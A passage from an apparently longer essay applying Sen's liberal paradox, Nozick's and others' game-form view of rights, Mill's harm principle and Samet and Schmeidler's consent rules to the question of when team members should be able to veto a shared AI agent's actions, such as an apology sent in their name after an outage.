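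Sen proposed a gentler version in 1976, the conditional Pareto principle, under which the group follows a unanimous preference only if everyone wants it to count. In Suzumura's reconstruction, a "liberal" is someone who withdraws any preference that clashes with what people want within their own protected spheres. A liberal keeps every preference about their own sphere, so being one doesn't require self-sacrifice. Sen's theorem for this version requires only one liberal, since a single withdrawal is enough to end unanimity. It also requires that the rights can't form a cycle, a condition that one-way vetoes meet.

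If Ana is a liberal, she notices that Ben's veto puts "neither" above "only Ben's", and hers puts "only Ben's" above "both". Together they put "neither" above "both", so she withdraws her preference for "both" and the agent sends nothing. The result would be the same if the liberal were a colleague with no message at stake, so any member of the team can cancel a preference that all of them share.

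In the bedroom example, the same principle lets both people have the colour they like. It works well there and badly after the outage, while the reverse is true of Gibbard's waiver. The two cases differ in why people care about each other's choices, so a method based only on rankings will probably get one of them wrong.

An agent would need to know which preferences to discount. Suzumura distinguishes active liberals, who know which of their preferences they want to withdraw, from passive ones, who know only that they want to respect other people's rights. For passive liberals, a "well-informed umpire" works out the details. If a shared agent acted as the umpire, it could have a good deal of discretion. In Blau's example, thirteen rankings of the four states fit the two people's rights, and the group's choice depends on which ranking the umpire picks and which person is the liberal.

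Chang offers a different test, based on Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences. A personal preference is about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and an external preference is about what other people should have. Dworkin's example is a white applicant to a segregated law school, who may favour segregation because it improves his own chances or because he has contempt for black people. Chang would ignore external preferences when members disagree, but count them when everyone prefers the same option. Everyone prefers "both" to "neither", so under this test Ana and Ben should waive the vetoes that block "both", so that both messages are sent.

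Chang's critics Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell imagined two reforms that affect everyone else in the same way, but one leaves a certain person a penny better off than before and the other leaves that person a penny worse off. They thought it odd that external preferences should count in the first case but not in the second, since such a small difference would then change the whole basis of the decision. Chang replies that the second reform makes someone worse off, however slightly, to satisfy other people's views about how others should live, while the first makes nobody worse off.

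In a team, a colleague who gives up nothing could end unanimity by slightly preferring that the agent send no apologies, perhaps from a general dislike of public confession. Chang would count that colleague's view, because it is no more external than the wishes Ana and Ben have for each other. But Chang adds that a bystander's objection only means that the Pareto principle no longer requires the trade. The objection doesn't give the bystander a right to forbid the trade. Ana and Ben could still approve their messages together if the rule for the team's other decisions allowed the agent to send them.

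Any agent would find it difficult to sort personal preferences from external ones. Ben may want Ana to apologise because he'll then carry less of the blame, which is a personal reason, or because he thinks she deserves the embarrassment, which is an external one. Both motives produce the same ranking. If the agent asks him, he'll probably mention the customer instead. If it guesses from his past messages, it decides whose wishes count based on a theory about his character that he may never see. Sen's version has a practical advantage here, because a member can tell the agent not to count their views about a colleague's message, and the agent doesn't have to judge anyone's motives.

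### Making the right narrower

The remaining replies change the right itself. In *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, Saari and Petron argue that the choices in Sen's cycles are less personal than they look. They would let a person decide a matter only if the decision has no "strong negative externality". A decision has one when someone else prefers the rejected state to the chosen one and ranks at least one other state between them. They prove that rights limited in this way never form a cycle with the Pareto principle, and that in every one of Sen's cycles, each member of the group suffers at least one such externality.

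One comparison is with noise laws, which the authorities enforce only when a neighbour minds enough to complain. The colour of a shirt is a private matter in most places, but not where it signals gang loyalty and could get someone killed.

In the apologies case, this limit cancels all four vetoes. Ben strongly objects when Ana blocks "both" in favour of "only Ben's", because he ranks "neither" between them. He also strongly objects when she blocks "only Ana's" in favour of "neither", because he ranks "both" between them. Ben's vetoes fail for the same reasons. Unanimity still rules out "neither". The limit removes the cycle, but it does so by taking away the veto that matters most to Ana, so nothing rules out sending her message alone.

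Saari and Petron mention that the limit could be less severe. At least two choices in each cycle have strong negative effects, but reversing one of them is enough to break the cycle. A group might choose which one to reverse by counting how many people each choice harms. If the team suspended only the vetoes against joining the other person, it would reach Gibbard's result and send both messages.

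A veto is also less likely to survive the limit in a larger team, because any one member's strong objection cancels it. If people ranked the four outcomes at random, each colleague would have a one in four chance of strongly opposing a given veto. The veto would survive only about 32% of the time in a team of five and about 8% in a team of ten. Whoever lists the options also gains some influence. If Ben ranks "both" immediately above "only Ben's", his objection to Ana's veto is weak. If someone then adds a slightly reworded joint apology and Ben ranks it between those two, his objection becomes strong, even though he cares no more than before.

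Saari and Petron also describe a remedy that leaves the rights unchanged. In any of Sen's cycles, someone who makes others much worse off can be made much worse off in return, so people who face such choices repeatedly can use tit-for-tat. If Ana blocks a joint apology this month, Ben can block one that she needs next month. Whether the threat works depends on how much each cares about the future, and a colleague about to leave the company may not care at all.

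Suzumura suggests limiting rights by fairness instead. A person may put *x* above *y* unless *y* is at least as just, judged by how badly off the worst-off person is in each. This test, John Rawls's "maximin" idea, requires comparing one person's position with another's. Suppose confessing alone is the worst position anyone on the team could be in. Then "both" is more just than "only Ben's", and Ana loses her veto against joining him. "Neither" is more just than "only Ana's", so she keeps her veto against confessing alone. The same holds for Ben, and the agent sends both messages.

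Suppose that Ana is on probation, and is worse off than everyone else on the team whatever the agent does. Justice then depends entirely on her position. Both of her vetoes stand, because each leads to a state that is better for her, and both of Ben's fail, because each leads to a state that is worse for her. The shared preference rules out "neither", so the only state left is "only Ben's", and the agent sends Ben's confession alone despite his refusal. Suzumura reaches a similar result in an example where a man loses a right for the sake of a worse-off disabled neighbour. This may be defensible as a principle for sharing burdens, but it means that Ben can lose the final say over who speaks in his name because a colleague is badly off.

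Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani propose a narrower principle in *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference* (2020). When a person's circumstances change and everyone else's stay the same, the principle forbids society to respond by turning its ranking against that person. They prove that even this conflicts with unanimity, because any rule that satisfies both unanimity and a general version of the principle makes one person a dictator.

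The principle would do little for Ana, because both of her choices affect other people. Her apology changes how the customer sees Ben, and her silence leaves him to explain the outage alone. If an agent gave members a veto only over changes that affect nobody else, Ana could stop it from reorganising her private notes, but hardly from sending an email that a customer will read.

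## Vetoes as steps in a procedure

A right can be a move that the rules allow a person to make, rather than a claim on how the group ranks outcomes. On this view, Ana exercises her veto by refusing, and the team's agent responds to that refusal whatever it knows about her preferences.

### Rights that remove options

The philosopher Robert Nozick took this view in 1974, in reply to Sen. He wrote, as quoted by the economist Mezzetti, that rights "do not determine a social ordering but instead set the constraints" on a social choice. People use their rights as they like, which fixes some features of the world. The group then chooses among the remaining outcomes, if any choice is left.

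If only Ana refuses, her refusal removes "both" and "only Ana's", and the team decides between "only Ben's" and "neither" by whatever rule it uses for other matters. If Ben refuses too, only "neither" is left. All five members still prefer "both" to "neither", but "both" is no longer available. No cycle can form, because a refusal removes outcomes without ranking them below anything.

Nozick also held that everyone can exercise their rights at once. This is true of vetoes over a shared agent, as long as the agent has the option of doing nothing. It isn't true of Sen's example, where Lewd and Prude can't both decide to read the only copy of the book. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, describe that example as an allocation problem, in which a planner has to give one object to one of several people. They contrast it with decisions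 that people make separately, such as what to wear or which religion to practise.

A shared agent can act as a planner, collecting everyone's rankings and picking an outcome, or it can ask members for their decisions and carry them out. An agent is acting as a planner if it waives Ana's veto because it calculates that using the veto would backfire.

### Two people choosing shirts

Economists and philosophers later restated Nozick's idea using game forms. A game form lists the moves open to each person and the outcome of each combination of moves, but not people's preferences. McQuillin and Sugden (2009) explain in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights* that a move is legitimate if it follows the rules. This doesn't imply that the rules are fair.

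In 1981, Peter Gärdenfors described rights as powers to confine the outcome to a certain set. Ana's veto lets her confine the outcome to "only Ben's" and "neither", but doesn't let her choose between them. Robert Sugden used a similar idea in 1985 to discuss whether particular procedures respect particular rights.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1991), in *Individual Rights Revisited*, argued that Sen's definition often conflicts with what people ordinarily mean by a right. In their counterexample, two men each own a white shirt and a blue one and may choose which to wear. One man, the matcher, wants their shirts to be the same colour, while the other, the contrarian, wants them to differ.

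| Rank | Matcher | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (best) | Both wear white | Matcher white, contrarian blue |
| 3 | Both wear blue | Matcher blue, contrarian white |
| 2 | Matcher white, contrarian blue | Both wear white |
| 1 (worst) | Matcher blue, contrarian white | Both wear blue |

The two men choose at the same time, and neither knows what the other wants, so each avoids the colour that could lead to his worst outcome. For both, that colour is blue, so both wear white.

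The matcher and the contrarian both wore white, but the contrarian would rather have worn blue beside the matcher's white shirt. Those two outcomes differ only in the contrarian's shirt, so if Sen's condition gives him power over that pair, the group must not end up with two white shirts. The result broke Sen's condition even though he exercised his right to choose a shirt and nobody stopped him from wearing blue.

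Pattanaik and Xu add that the result depends on more than preferences. If both men had gambled on their best outcome instead of playing safe, the matcher would have worn white and the contrarian blue. Even an agent that knew two members' rankings perfectly might therefore have to ask them what they would choose.

The same pattern holds in the dispute over formal and friendly apologies, where Ana wants to match Ben and he wants to differ. Their rankings formed a cycle, but if each submits a tone without seeing the other's, the agent sends the resulting pair of apologies, even though either Ana or Ben will wish they had chosen differently.

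### Buchanan's objection

The economist James Buchanan thought that Sen had misdescribed what people choose. A social state already includes whether Ana's message goes out, so once the group has chosen a state, Ana has nothing left to decide. Buchanan argued that people choose actions, and that outcomes result from everyone's actions together.

Buchanan presented this criticism in a 1975 talk. According to Kliemt, in *Buchanan as a Classical Liberal*, the audience thought he had missed the point, and he was discouraged from publishing it. It appeared in 1996, in an exchange that the historical review *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* counts as one of the two main debates about Sen's liberalism. Sen often drew attention to the criticism, though he considered it mistaken.

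Kliemt thinks Buchanan was right about institutions but wrong about value judgements. Institutions can give two people separate sets of permitted actions without contradiction. But if each person's preferences determine how the group must judge outcomes, the required judgements can conflict, whatever the institutions. This distinction seems fair. Sen's theorem limits how a team can judge the results of its vetoes, but doesn't stop the team from using them.

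Buchanan's objection is strongest against an agent that acts as a planner. If the agent correctly predicts that Ana would refuse and holds her message without asking her, she gets the outcome she wanted but hasn't decided anything.

### Why both still refuse

Suppose the agent asks Ana and Ben separately whether to allow or block the message in their own name, and sends each message that is allowed. The numbers below are their earlier rankings of the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

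| | Ben allows | Ben blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana allows** | Both go out (Ana 3, Ben 3) | Only Ana's goes out (Ana 1, Ben 4) |
| **Ana blocks** | Only Ben's goes out (Ana 4, Ben 1) | Neither goes out (Ana 2, Ben 2) |

If Ben allows his message, Ana gets 4 by blocking hers and 3 by allowing it. If Ben blocks his, she gets 2 by blocking and 1 by allowing. Blocking is better for each of them whatever the other does, so both block. The agent then sends nothing, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

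The contradiction is gone, because the rules specify what the agent should do after every pair of answers and never require it to override a refusal. But the loss remains, because the customer still gets no apology.

Economists call an outcome inefficient if everyone prefers another available one. *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2008) stresses that game forms were never meant to remove this problem. It credits *Game Forms, Rights, and the Efficiency of Social Outcomes* (Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, 1997) with showing that several natural variants of Sen's impossibility still hold when rights are game forms.

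Sen replied in 1992, "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'". Someone has to decide which moves each person may make, and he thought the connection with his approach would become clear once people examined the reasons for that decision.

Suzumura and Yoshihara give an example with a smoker and a non-smoker in a train compartment. The railway could let the smoker smoke freely, leaving the non-smoker to stay or go, or it could require the non-smoker's permission. The smoker would most like to smoke alone, but would rather smoke in company than not smoke at all. The non-smoker would most like clean air, and would rather leave than sit in the smoke. The smoker therefore smokes and the non-smoker leaves under the first rule, while nobody smokes under the second. Both rules are clear game forms, and the railway can hardly choose between them without considering whether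 smoking or clean air matters more.

The same applies to a team that must decide whether its agent may send a message unless someone objects. Suzumura and Yoshihara suggest choosing the rules before anyone's preferences about a particular case are known. They give conditions under which a democratic procedure can choose rules that are liberal, efficient and workable for every combination of preferences. A team could agree on its rules before it knows who will have to apologise for the next outage.

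Preferences may change too. In his rejoinder, *Rights*, Sen (1996) said that the paradox points to concerns that matter when people form preferences in a society where their lives are interdependent. If Ana and Ben each came to prefer apologising together to letting the other apologise alone, neither would gain by blocking while the other allowed.

### What a designer has to specify

The table assumes that Ana and Ben each answer once, in time, and without seeing the other's answer. A real agent needs a rule for each of these. McQuillin and Sugden complain that a game form for a simple sale must list every offer, counter-offer and message, although many such lists are consistent with the same right of free contract. These details are too much for a general theory of rights, but a designer has to settle them. Deb (2004), in *Rights as alternative game forms*, counts protocol as one of three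 dimensions of a right, alongside autonomy and power.

Suppose Ana is on a flight and can't answer. Ben can, and he blocks his own message because that is better for him whether or not hers is sent. If the agent treats Ana's silence as permission, it sends only her message, which is her worst outcome, and she can use her veto only when she has an internet connection. If it treats silence as refusal, it sends neither message, and an absent member can hold up the team without meaning to.

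Suppose Ana and Ben are both online and can see each other's refusals immediately. Refusals are final, and silence counts as permission. If the window closes at six o'clock, each can wait until the last moment and refuse when it is too late for the other to respond. Both refuse, and the agent sends nothing.

A designer can change this result by giving the other person another hour after each refusal. If Ana refuses, Ben sees that he is about to apologise alone, so he refuses too. Ana ends up with "neither", which she likes less than "both". Waiting is safe for her because she'll have an hour to respond if Ben refuses. Neither person has a reason to refuse first, so the window closes and the agent sends both apologies.

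Ana and Ben keep their full vetoes under this rule, and the agent doesn't need to know how they rank the outcomes. Unlike a linked approval, the rule leaves Ben free to apologise alone after Ana refuses. But it works only if each expects the other to respond. If Ben is on a flight, Ana can refuse and leave him to apologise alone. The designer can prevent this by counting silence during the extra hour as a refusal.

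The rule delays the agent by at most an hour when there are two messages, but with five the delay could reach four hours as one person after another refuses. The rule would also work poorly for the dispute over tone if members could keep changing their answers. Ana would switch to match Ben, he would switch to differ from her, and each change would reopen the window, so the agent might never send anything. For that dispute, the designer could collect both answers privately and reveal them together.

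**Who sees a refusal.** The extra hour helps Ben only if he sees Ana's refusal. Their manager doesn't need to see it, and might punish her for it. Pattanaik and Xu argue that a right to do something usually includes protection from punishment for doing it, and that a list of permitted physical actions can't fully express this protection. For example, an employer may be free to dismiss a worker for laziness but not for being a Muslim. The physical action is the same in both cases, so the rule has to refer, at least indirectly, to the employer's motive.

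Other duties don't depend on motives. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of a debtor who must repay a loan when the lender asks, whatever the debtor's reasons for not wanting to. An agent's duty to hold Ana's message after she refuses doesn't depend on motives either, so software can enforce it and record whether the message was held. It would be much harder to build software that could detect whether the manager later gave Ana a bad review because she refused.

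A record of everyone's moves can also fail to show a violation. Pattanaik and Xu imagine a woman with a new legal right to go out alone, whose husband will punish her if she does. They doubt that the threat violates her right if she would rather stay at home anyway, but they think it does if she would otherwise go out. In both cases she stays at home and her husband never carries out the threat. Similarly, an agent's log could show that Ana allowed her message but not that she did so because her manager had threatened her.

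**Delegating and revoking.** Before her flight, Ana could let someone else decide for her. If she chooses Ben, he has a reason to allow her message and block his own, so the designer might exclude delegates who have a stake in the same decision. The designer must also decide whether Ana can take her power back, and whether she can give it up permanently.

McQuillin and Sugden give the example of a mine owner who wants workers to attend a particular church. Under one set of rules, an employment contract can specify whether a worker attends, and the worker then needs the owner's consent to change that. Under another, the worker can always decide for himself. Before the worker takes the job, both sets of rules give each person the same powers over the outcome. The worker can stay unemployed and choose whether to attend church, and the owner can refuse to hire him. A list of what each person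 can guarantee at the start therefore doesn't show whether the worker can sign away his right to decide.

A company could likewise require Ana to hand her veto to her manager in order to be in the channel. A veto she can't give away would protect her from this demand but make it harder for her to strike a bargain. If she can withdraw her permission until the agent sends the messages, Ben can't rely on it when deciding whether to give his. One compromise is to let members make a binding commitment about a single message but not let them give up their vetoes over future ones.

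**Undoing an act.** Suppose the agent posts both apologies on an internal status page, where Ana and Ben can each delete their own. If Ana deletes hers, Ben can respond by deleting his, leaving them with "neither", so both have a reason to leave the apologies up, as with the extra hour. The agent could reasonably treat silence as permission here, although deleting a post doesn't make colleagues forget what they have read. Ana can't delete an email once it is sent, so the agent has a stronger reason to wait for her answer before sending one.

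## Deciding which acts concern only one member

An agent can hold a message until Ana answers only if someone has already decided that she may stop it. Sen's theorem and game forms both take such assignments of vetoes as given. The obvious way to assign them is to ask whom each act concerns, and Mill made the classic attempt to say what that means.

### Mill's test

In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill gives society jurisdiction over any conduct that "affects prejudicially the interests of others". He thinks people should be free to do whatever affects nobody else's interests, "or needs not affect them unless they like". Mill was writing about what people do themselves, but a veto governs what an agent does for them. The closest equivalent to Ana's own conduct is her refusal, so the test for a shared agent is whether her refusal damages anyone else's interests.

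Mill expected the objection that nobody is "an entirely isolated being". A man who squanders his property hurts the people he supported with it. If he ruins his health, he can no longer do what he owes to others, and either way he sets a bad example. The jurist James Fitzjames Stephen pressed this objection in 1873. According to Gray (1979), in *Mill*, Stephen thought that sorting acts into those that affect oneself and those that affect others was like sorting them into acts that happen in time and acts that happen in space, when every act happens in both.

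Mill admits that a person's private conduct can affect others, but he counts only some of those effects. Conduct stops being a person's own affair if it breaks a "distinct and assignable obligation" to someone, or if it causes definite damage or a definite risk of it. He calls anything vaguer "constructive injury", which he says society can bear for the sake of freedom. For example, he would not punish someone just for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty.

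By this standard, much depends on Ana's job. If she is responsible for reporting faults to customers, her refusal breaks an assignable duty to the company. If she isn't, and Ben merely finds it awkward to write alone, the refusal is her own business. If Ben would lose his bonus because she refused, he would suffer definite damage. Jobs consist largely of assignable duties, so Mill's answer protects much less at work than at home.

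But another of Mill's examples limits what follows from a breach. He says a man who can't pay his debts because of his extravagance deserves punishment for not paying, and would deserve it equally if he had lost the money in a prudent investment. Likewise, the company may hold Ana to account for a report she owed and didn't write. But that doesn't entitle the agent to write the report as Ana, just as an unpaid debt doesn't entitle a creditor to forge the debtor's signature on a cheque.

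Mill also had a practical argument for leaving people alone. He thought a majority is often right about conduct that affects its own interests, but as likely to be wrong as right about what is good for somebody else. Ana's colleagues can tell whether her silence has made their week harder, but they are much worse placed to judge whether she would feel better if she confessed.

### Effects and interests

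In a 1960 paper, "A Re-reading of Mill on Liberty", the political theorist J. C. Rees argued that Mill's test was whether an act affects other people's interests. Rees thought critics had misread Mill as protecting only acts with no effect on others, which would exclude almost every act worth protecting. In *The Traditional Interpretation*, a chapter on the Victorian Web, the philosopher C. L. Ten explains the difference. Whether an act affects someone is a question of fact, and it may do so only because that person is unusually sensitive. Whether it affects their interests depends partly on standards about what is important. A colleague who winces at Ana's exclamation marks is affected by her message but has no interest at stake, while Ben does have one if the message could keep him from being promoted.

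Rees drew those standards from society, writing that interests "depend for their existence on social recognition". The philosopher Richard Wollheim replied that this makes Mill's principle relativistic and conservative. Suppose people at one company expect colleagues never to discuss blame in front of a customer, while another company publishes a frank account of every outage. On Rees's reading, Ben has an interest at the first company in what Ana's message says about him, and perhaps none at the second. The reading also lets the majority set the boundary, although Mill wanted to limit the majority's power over individuals. Gray adds that a committed puritan could claim an interest in living among people who behave properly.

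Relativism seems less damaging in a team than in a whole society, because colleagues can find out what their company expects and can leave more easily than citizens can. The charge of conservatism is more serious in a team, because customs about software that writes in people's names have had little time to form. An agent that waited for a settled expectation before recognising Ana's interest in her own name might go on sending messages for years.

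Other readings try to define interests without relying on custom. Ted Honderich proposed that the relevant interests are those people ought to have according to the principle of utility. One objection, in the chapter on the Victorian Web, is that Mill might then as well have applied utility directly. To do that, an agent would have to estimate everyone's welfare before each message, which brings back the weighted sum that a veto was supposed to replace. D. G. Brown, whom Gray finds persuasive, understood interests as plain matters of a person's own advantage, such as Ben's pay. His reading is easier to apply, but under it most decisions at work also affect someone else's interests.

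Ten doubts that Mill separated interests from effects, because Mill uses the two words interchangeably. On Ten's account, the distinction that matters to Mill is between direct and indirect effects, and an effect is indirect if it reaches people only because they dislike the conduct or think it wrong. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* adds that Mill doesn't count such reactions as harms at all, even as small ones that freedom outweighs. An agent that followed Mill would give no weight to a colleague's distaste for Ana's tone, however many colleagues shared it. This rule excludes fewer complaints than a limit based on how strongly others object, like Saari and Petron's, because the agent would still consider Ben's complaint about his promotion.

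In *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, Saunders gives up trying to sort acts by whom they concern and argues that Mill should have permitted interference only to prevent harm to which the person harmed has not consented. Under this principle, if Ben is happy for Ana's message to mention his slow response, his stake in it is no reason to interfere. The principle also explains why it is wrong to send a confession that Ana has refused. But an agent can't observe harm directly, and it needs some way to work out whose consent to seek.

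### Five criteria and five acts

A designer will look for facts that software can check. Five candidates are whose name is on the act, whose account or property it uses, whom it binds, whose information it reveals, and whose interests it may harm. An agent can often read the name and the account from its own records. Assessing harm takes the most judgement, and harm is the criterion closest to Rees's.

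The table applies them to five things an agent might do for Ana's team. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and details could change many of them.

| Act | Name on it | Account or property | Whom it binds | Information revealed | Interests it may harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message in Ana's name to a shared customer | Ana | Company | Ana, perhaps the company | Ana, perhaps Ben | Ana, Ben, the company |
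| Edit to Ana's section of a joint document | All the authors | Company | Whoever must deliver what it promises | Usually nobody | Ana, the other authors |
| Correction of an error in Ana's code | Whoever asked for it | Company | Nobody | Ana | Nobody, if it is right |
| Change to Ana's calendar | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana, the people she was to meet |
| Summary of Ana's performance | Her manager | Company | Nobody | Ana | Ana |

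If an act counts as Ana's only when all five criteria point to her and nobody else, she cannot veto any of the five acts. Even the calendar change doesn't qualify, because moving a meeting may inconvenience the people she was to meet. If one criterion is enough, she can veto all five, and Ben can also veto her message. The phrase "concerns only one member" therefore gives a team little guidance until the team picks a criterion.

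The code is the clearest case against deciding whom an act concerns by whom it reveals information about. Correcting the code reveals that Ana made a mistake, so on that criterion she could keep the mistake in the product to avoid embarrassment. The performance summary is a harder case. It is about Ana and could cost her a pay rise, so the information and harm criteria both suggest that it concerns only her. Yet if everyone could stop the agent from summarising their work, managers would receive summaries only of the people who expected to do well. Ana has a good claim to see the summary and correct its facts, but not to veto it.

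A test based on ownership has the opposite problem, because it would leave employees with no protected sphere at all. The company owns the document, the code and the mail account, and it probably pays for the calendar too. The table lists the calendar as Ana's only because she uses it.

Going by names and commitments gives more sensible results. Ana decides about the calendar, because accepting a meeting commits her to attend, and about the message, at least while it binds only her. Others decide about the code and the summary. For the document, her case depends on whether readers see the section as hers. If her name is above it, an edit changes what she appears to have said. If the section is unsigned, an edit changes only what the team has said, even though people often feel that text they wrote belongs to them.

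An example in *Between Liberalism and Democracy* (Samet and Schmeidler, 1998) suggests why these two criteria do better. A person's reading of a book cannot be separated from that person. If Adam changes his name to Barry, Adam's reading of the book becomes Barry's. A person's apple is different, because we can easily imagine a society in which the same apple belongs to someone else. Ana's code and her section are like the apple, because her manager could reassign both to Ben. Nobody can reassign her apology, because an apology from Ben would be a different act.

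A link of this kind doesn't prove that Ana should have a veto, since her mistakes are also permanently linked to her. Samet and Schmeidler say that such links might justify liabilities instead of rights. Ana's link to the faulty update is a reason for her to answer for it, but her link to an apology in her name is a reason to ask her before sending it. The customer will take the apology as her own view, which it may not be if she objects to sending it.

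A rule that covers only messages naming Ana is also easy to evade. The agent could write that "the engineer who shipped the update" is sorry, and a customer who has worked with the team for a year will know who that is. A sensible rule would cover any message that readers will take as Ana speaking, whether or not it contains her name. Her veto would not cover a message that only reports what she did, in the company's voice, even if she dislikes it.

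### What it costs to ask everyone

Several cells of the table name more than one person. A team could decide that an act in one of these cells is not self-regarding. Nobody would then have a personal veto over it, and Ana would lose hers over the apology. The team could instead give a veto to everyone the act affects, but this soon becomes unworkable, even though it seems more respectful.

If an act needs the agreement of *n* people, and each agrees independently with probability 0.9, it passes with probability 0.9ⁿ. This is 59% for five people, as with linked approvals, and 35% for ten. Once seven people must agree, the act is more likely to fail than to pass. For ten people to pass an act 90% of the time, each would have to agree about 99% of the time.

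Colleagues rarely answer independently, because they hear the same arguments and tend to want the same things. If all ten always gave the same answer, the act would pass 90% of the time, so real teams presumably fall somewhere between 35% and 90%. The agent also has to wait for the slowest of the ten to answer, even when all of them agree.

*The Calculus of Consent*, which Buchanan wrote with Gordon Tullock in 1962, gives economists a standard way to weigh this. It distinguishes two costs of any rule for group decisions. *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* describes them as the costs that a decision imposes on people who didn't agree to it, and the costs of taking part in the decision, such as time spent deliberating. Requiring more people to agree reduces the first and usually raises the second. A rational person choosing a rule in advance would minimise the expected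 total. If an irreversible message confesses to a fault, being overruled would harm Ana a lot, and asking her takes only one notification. Asking the other four members as well would protect them from much smaller losses and make it more likely that the customer hears nothing.

Mill assigned to the individual the part of life in which "it is chiefly the individual that is interested", and "chiefly" allows others to have some interest too. A team can apply the same standard by giving the veto over an act to the one person whom the act most directly represents or commits, and letting everyone else give their views in some other way.

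### Requiring some colleagues to agree

Giving Ana a veto doesn't settle what happens when she says yes. Samet and Schmeidler (2003) defined a family of "consent rules" that range from complete individual control to majority decision. They had in mind questions such as who may read a certain book or stand for office. A candidate for office usually needs some supporters to be nominated, but far fewer than a majority.

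Applied to Ana's message, a consent rule works as follows. Every member says yes or no, and Ana counts as one of them. Two numbers, *s* and *t*, then settle the matter:

- If Ana says yes, the message goes out if at least *s* members say yes. Otherwise it doesn't.
- If Ana says no, the message stays unsent if at least *t* members say no. Otherwise it goes out.

Ana has a personal veto when *t* = 1, because her refusal alone is then enough to stop the agent. In a team of five with *s* = 3 and *t* = 1, the agent sends nothing if Ana refuses, even if the other four are in favour. If she agrees, at least two of the others must also agree before it sends anything.

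| *s* | *t* | What happens to Ana's message in a team of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ana decides both ways |
| 1 | 3 | Her yes is enough; her no needs two colleagues |
| 3 | 1 | Her no is enough; her yes needs two colleagues |
| 3 | 3 | The majority decides |
| 5 | 1 | The message goes out only if all five agree |

Samet and Schmeidler also require *s* + *t* to be at most *n* + 2, where *n* is the number of members. Without that limit, Ana could get her message sent by opposing it. Suppose a team of five sets *s* = 5 and *t* = 3, which exceeds the limit of 7. If Ana and three colleagues say yes and one says no, the message fails because it needs five yeses. If Ana then switches to no, the message goes out because there are only two noes and blocking it takes three. *Fine-Grained View on Bribery for Group Identification* (2021) describes the limit as a way to prevent people the group has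 turned down from succeeding by turning themselves down. This can't happen with *t* = 1, because Ana's no is then enough to block her message.

Under the rule with *s* = 3 and *t* = 1, the message goes out about 90% of the time if each of the five says yes independently with probability 0.9, compared with 59% when all five must agree. Nearly all the failures come from Ana's refusals. Requiring two colleagues to agree barely raises the risk of deadlock, and it stops her from committing the company to something that most of the team thinks reckless.

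This kind of veto also resists tampering with the membership. Yang and Dimitrov (2016), in *How Hard Is It to Control A Group?*, studied whether an outsider can change the result of a consent rule by adding people, removing them or splitting the group. None of these can overturn Ana's refusal when *t* = 1, but they can under majority rule with *s* = *t* = 3. For example, if Ana and two colleagues refuse, the message stays unsent, but if a manager removes one of those colleagues from the channel and the thresholds stay the same, only two refusals remain and the message goes out. Even with *t* = 1, someone could add friendly members to help a yes from Ana reach three, which affects the company's protection but not Ana's.

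Consent rules rest on the assumption that each question concerns only one person. They set how many colleagues must side with Ana on an act that concerns only her, but provide no way to decide whether it does.

### Who may draw the line

An obvious proposal is to let the people an act affects decide together who counts as affected. This is a version of an old puzzle about groups that define their own membership. In *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, Kasher and Rubinstein consider cases such as who counts as a Sikh, if Sikhs are to guard certain temples. Each person has a view about who belongs, and some rule must combine those views into one list of members.

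Under the liberal rule, anyone who claims to belong to the group does belong. Under a dictatorship, one person draws up the list of members. Kasher had earlier proposed starting with the people whom everyone accepts, adding anyone whom at least one person on the list accepts, and repeating until the list stops growing.

None of these works well for deciding whom Ana's message affects. Under the liberal rule, any member can gain a say over the message by declaring an interest. Kasher's method would start with Ana, whom everyone accepts as affected. Ana names Ben, because the message implies that he was slow. Ben names the colleague who wrote the on-call schedule, that colleague names the manager who approved it, and the list may well grow to include the whole team. A dictatorship at least produces a short list, but in practice the dictator would be the administrator or the agent.

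Samet and Schmeidler prove that only the liberal rule satisfies four conditions: outsiders' opinions about who is inside the group make no difference, an extra vote in someone's favour never counts against them, each person's status depends only on opinions about that person, and asking who is in gives the same answer as asking who is out. If a team insists that only affected people may say who is affected, and accepts the other three conditions, anyone can join the group by claiming to be affected.

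A team therefore has good reason to let someone else decide which acts concern only one member, and this need not be unfair. Kasher and Rubinstein suggest that fairness may require some self-definition in political groups but doesn't require it in professional ones, and a software team is much more like a professional group than a political one.

The team should sort acts by kind before a dispute arises. After an outage, Ana has a motive to call her mistakes private, and her manager has a motive to call her apology company business. Suzumura and Yoshihara's argument about choosing rules early would support this approach. A short list would cover most cases: messages that speak as a member, commitments of a member's time, and edits to signed text. Some acts will still fit no category. If the agent classifies these itself, it decides who has a veto, so it should ask when the act is hard to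 undo and a short delay would do little harm.

### Work done for an employer

The company has a strong claim to most of what its agent handles. It pays Ana to write code and documents, answers to customers for them, and has to keep them working when she is on holiday or has left. Samet and Schmeidler mention John Locke's argument that people come to own things by working on them. Ana could say this about her section of the document, but her employer can reply that her salary paid for it. If the company had no right to correct her code over her objection, it would have to leave customers with a fault because the person who caused it preferred not to discuss it. Even her calendar is partly the company's concern, since it may reasonably expect her at meetings during working hours.

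Ana's salary pays for her effort, and perhaps her discretion about company affairs, but it is harder to argue that it also pays for the use of her name and her word. An apology in her name tells the customer what she believes about her own conduct, and it affects the reputation she takes to her next job. Sending it after she refuses also misleads the customer, who has no veto and no way to know that she objected. Mill lists "falsehood or duplicity" in dealing with others among the acts that society may condemn, so the agent's message could fail his test even if Ana's silence would not.

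The company usually loses little by respecting this claim, because it can still apologise in its own name. But it can't fix a fault in her code without changing the code. This largely explains why it seems reasonable to let her veto the use of her name but not changes to her code.

The argument is weaker for some jobs. A customer support worker may send two hundred replies a day signed with a first name, which readers understand as little more than a label for the company. Holding each reply for the worker's approval would defeat the purpose of using an agent. The worker could instead agree in advance to routine replies and keep a veto over anything unusual, such as an admission of personal fault. Agreeing in advance meets Mill's condition that the act need not affect people "unless they like".

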